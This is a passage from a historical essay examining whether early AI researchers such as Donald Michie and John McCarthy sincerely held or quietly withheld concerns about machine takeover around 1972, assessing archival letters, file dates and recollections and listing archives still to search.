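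Michie's next actions don't look like withholding either. In February 1973, with his funding at risk, he published an article in *Nature* that included the takeover poll and the warning about uncontrollable city networks. Its first reference is to Lighthill's report. He then spent several years looking for money to study the subject further.

Talk of danger might not have hurt him. Lighthill complained that AI had achieved too little, and warning that machines may take over implies that AI will work. A researcher accused of failure might therefore have had more reason to mention control risk than to hide it.

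McCarthy's case is different because ARPA, not the Science Research Council, paid for his laboratory. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he called progress in the theory of AI disappointingly slow and wrote that nobody could define a programme with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence in a specific time. In December 1972, in notes meant to justify further support from ARPA, he gave the same range of five to five hundred years that he had given Michie. If he had been shaping his opinions to please his sponsor, we would expect him to have promised results.

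So McCarthy told a colleague and a sponsor much the same thing about timing, and told both that control would have to wait until people understood intelligence better. The simplest explanation is that he believed it. His consistency isn't proof, since postponement also suited him by allowing him to carry on with his research.

In keeping with Powell's suspicion, he described the danger more vaguely the more directly he was writing about funding. He wrote of a machine that controls its designer only in the letter to Michie. In the memo he mentioned AI getting out of hand, but only to assure readers that people can prevent it. In the notes that argued for more money, he wrote merely that greater problem-solving power would raise "serious problems of what to do with this resource". This could easily be chance in three documents by one man, particularly because only the letter was mainly about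 consequences. Still, withheld concern would produce the same pattern, and it would be worth looking for in other people's papers.

Balfour's doubts also count against a purely financial explanation. He wrote to Michie in June 1972 that he wasn't sure the time was right for such an exercise. He was a banker with no AI laboratory to protect, so his doubts were presumably sincere.

On balance, Powell has shown that the participants knew about the risks and that waiting was convenient for them, but not that they were insincere about it. McCarthy's postponement is better explained as sincere, and Michie was openly interested in the subject throughout.

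### How far to trust private papers

McCarthy's letter was less private than such letters are usually said to be. Powell cites a text of the same date from the Rockefeller files, describes it as McCarthy's planned speech, and quotes a sentence that also appears in the letter, so the funder evidently had a copy. McCarthy had written out his position for a meeting and may well have expected others to read it. Letters to a friend or relative who had nothing to do with the project would be a better test for withheld concern.

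File dates can mislead too, because they may record only when someone last saved or copied the text. The Stanford computer files include two copies of the letter, with file dates of May 1972 and October 1973, although McCarthy dated the letter itself 21 April 1972. The memo has a file date of 11 May 1973, so McCarthy had written it by then, but he could have written it some time earlier. An argument that he was reacting to a particular event would need better evidence of when he wrote it.

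Archives also overrepresent famous people. Michie and McCarthy ran laboratories, and institutions kept their papers. Most of the students and programmers who wrote AI papers in 1972 left no such collection. Conference files can obscure who took part. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a "bona fide member" of the Villa Serbelloni conference, but the villa's director grouped her with the participants' wives and Green left her out of his outline, so it is now hard to tell what she contributed.

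The ten men aren't a fair sample of the field either. Michie mostly invited people he knew, and a researcher who thought the subject ridiculous would probably have declined. McCarthy's case is informative partly because he had little enthusiasm for the meeting. If he had a worked-out view of how control might fail, perhaps other unenthusiastic researchers did too, though few of them had probably thought about intelligent machines for as long.

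Inferring that researchers were not worried because their archives contain no mention of worry is another argument from silence. It is often weaker than the same argument from published work, because people throw letters away and have many of their franker conversations in person. A single letter can prove that a researcher was worried, but the lack of one proves very little, especially if the researcher was trying to hide the worry.

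Private papers can also explain why someone left a subject out of their published work. *Biology in machine intelligence* (Narayanan, 2026) quotes a 1977 letter from Michie to the biologist Sydney Brenner. Michie, who had trained as a biologist, told Brenner that he used this background in developing his approach to complexity. Yet he never mentioned biology when presenting the work, because he was "not logically required to do so". He was writing about a source of ideas rather than a danger, but the remit reading relies on the same reasoning.

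Recollections need more caution than letters because the person remembering knows what happened next. Since 2014, researchers who once ignored control risk have had a reason to remember some early doubts, and those who dismissed it have had a reason to remember having good grounds. Boden got McCarthy's attendance wrong even though she had no obvious motive to. Recollections are safer to use as clues to which documents to look for.

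On 25 August 2026 the Guardian published a letter from Jonathan Michie, Donald's son, replying to the historian Jill Lepore, who had asked in the paper why nobody listened to early warnings about AI. In the opening, as reproduced in AInauten News' *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored* (2026), he wrote that his father had led an international group that discussed the matter in 1972. He recalled the group's concerns as political tyranny, the erosion of human autonomy and social coercion driven by automation.

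All three are in Green's outline in some form. But Powell had published the outline's contents three years earlier, so the letter isn't independent confirmation. Jonathan Michie was also answering an article called "Democracy v the machine", which would naturally have brought tyranny and coercion to mind. If his letter were the only record of the meeting, we would know that the group had worried about tyranny but might not know that it had listed a loss of control through systems that people can't understand.

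### Files still to search

Powell worked mainly from two collections and was interested in social responsibility in general. Someone looking specifically for attitudes to control risk could go back to both and then try several others:

- **The Rockefeller Archive Center.** Michie gave each participant two copies of his questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. If the completed forms survive, they would show whether five days of discussion changed anyone's answer on takeover. A man who had already rejected the idea shouldn't have moved much, while a man with no settled view might have.
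- **Michie's papers at the British Library.** Narayanan, a doctoral student who is working on them, reports that they arrived in two batches, in 2004 and 2008, and are open to researchers. They might contain the names of the 67 people in the poll, their forms, or replies to the Spetsai invitations.
- **McCarthy's papers and computer files at Stanford.** His papers include a book proposal from June 1973, "Technology and the enhancement of man". The computer files include messages he saved in 1975 and mail he sent in 1983. Many are routine (in one, somebody called Ito, perhaps the man from Mitsubishi, asks for a meeting), but a computer can search them for phrases such as "out of hand".
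- **Editors' and referees' files.** Bernard Meltzer, another of the people who couldn't come to the Villa Serbelloni, was the founding editor of *Artificial Intelligence*. He also edited the *Machine Intelligence* volumes with Michie, and they printed Gregory's paper on social implications in one of them. Their correspondence may include the submission lists and referees' reports needed to test for boundary-work. The programme committees of IJCAI and AAAI may have left similar records.
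- **ARPA's records.** Grant proposals and reviews might show whether researchers raised the danger with their sponsor, and whether officials discouraged them.
- **Good's correspondence.** Researchers who read his article may have written to him about it. A letter telling him why he was wrong would be direct evidence of rejection, which is hard to find in print.

A historian who searches these files for worried researchers will probably find a few, because almost any large correspondence contains an alarming remark or two. To learn how common such remarks were, she should choose the letters before reading them, for example by taking every letter a laboratory director wrote in one month of each year. As with the full-text count, she would also need to count mentions of another consequence of AI for comparison.
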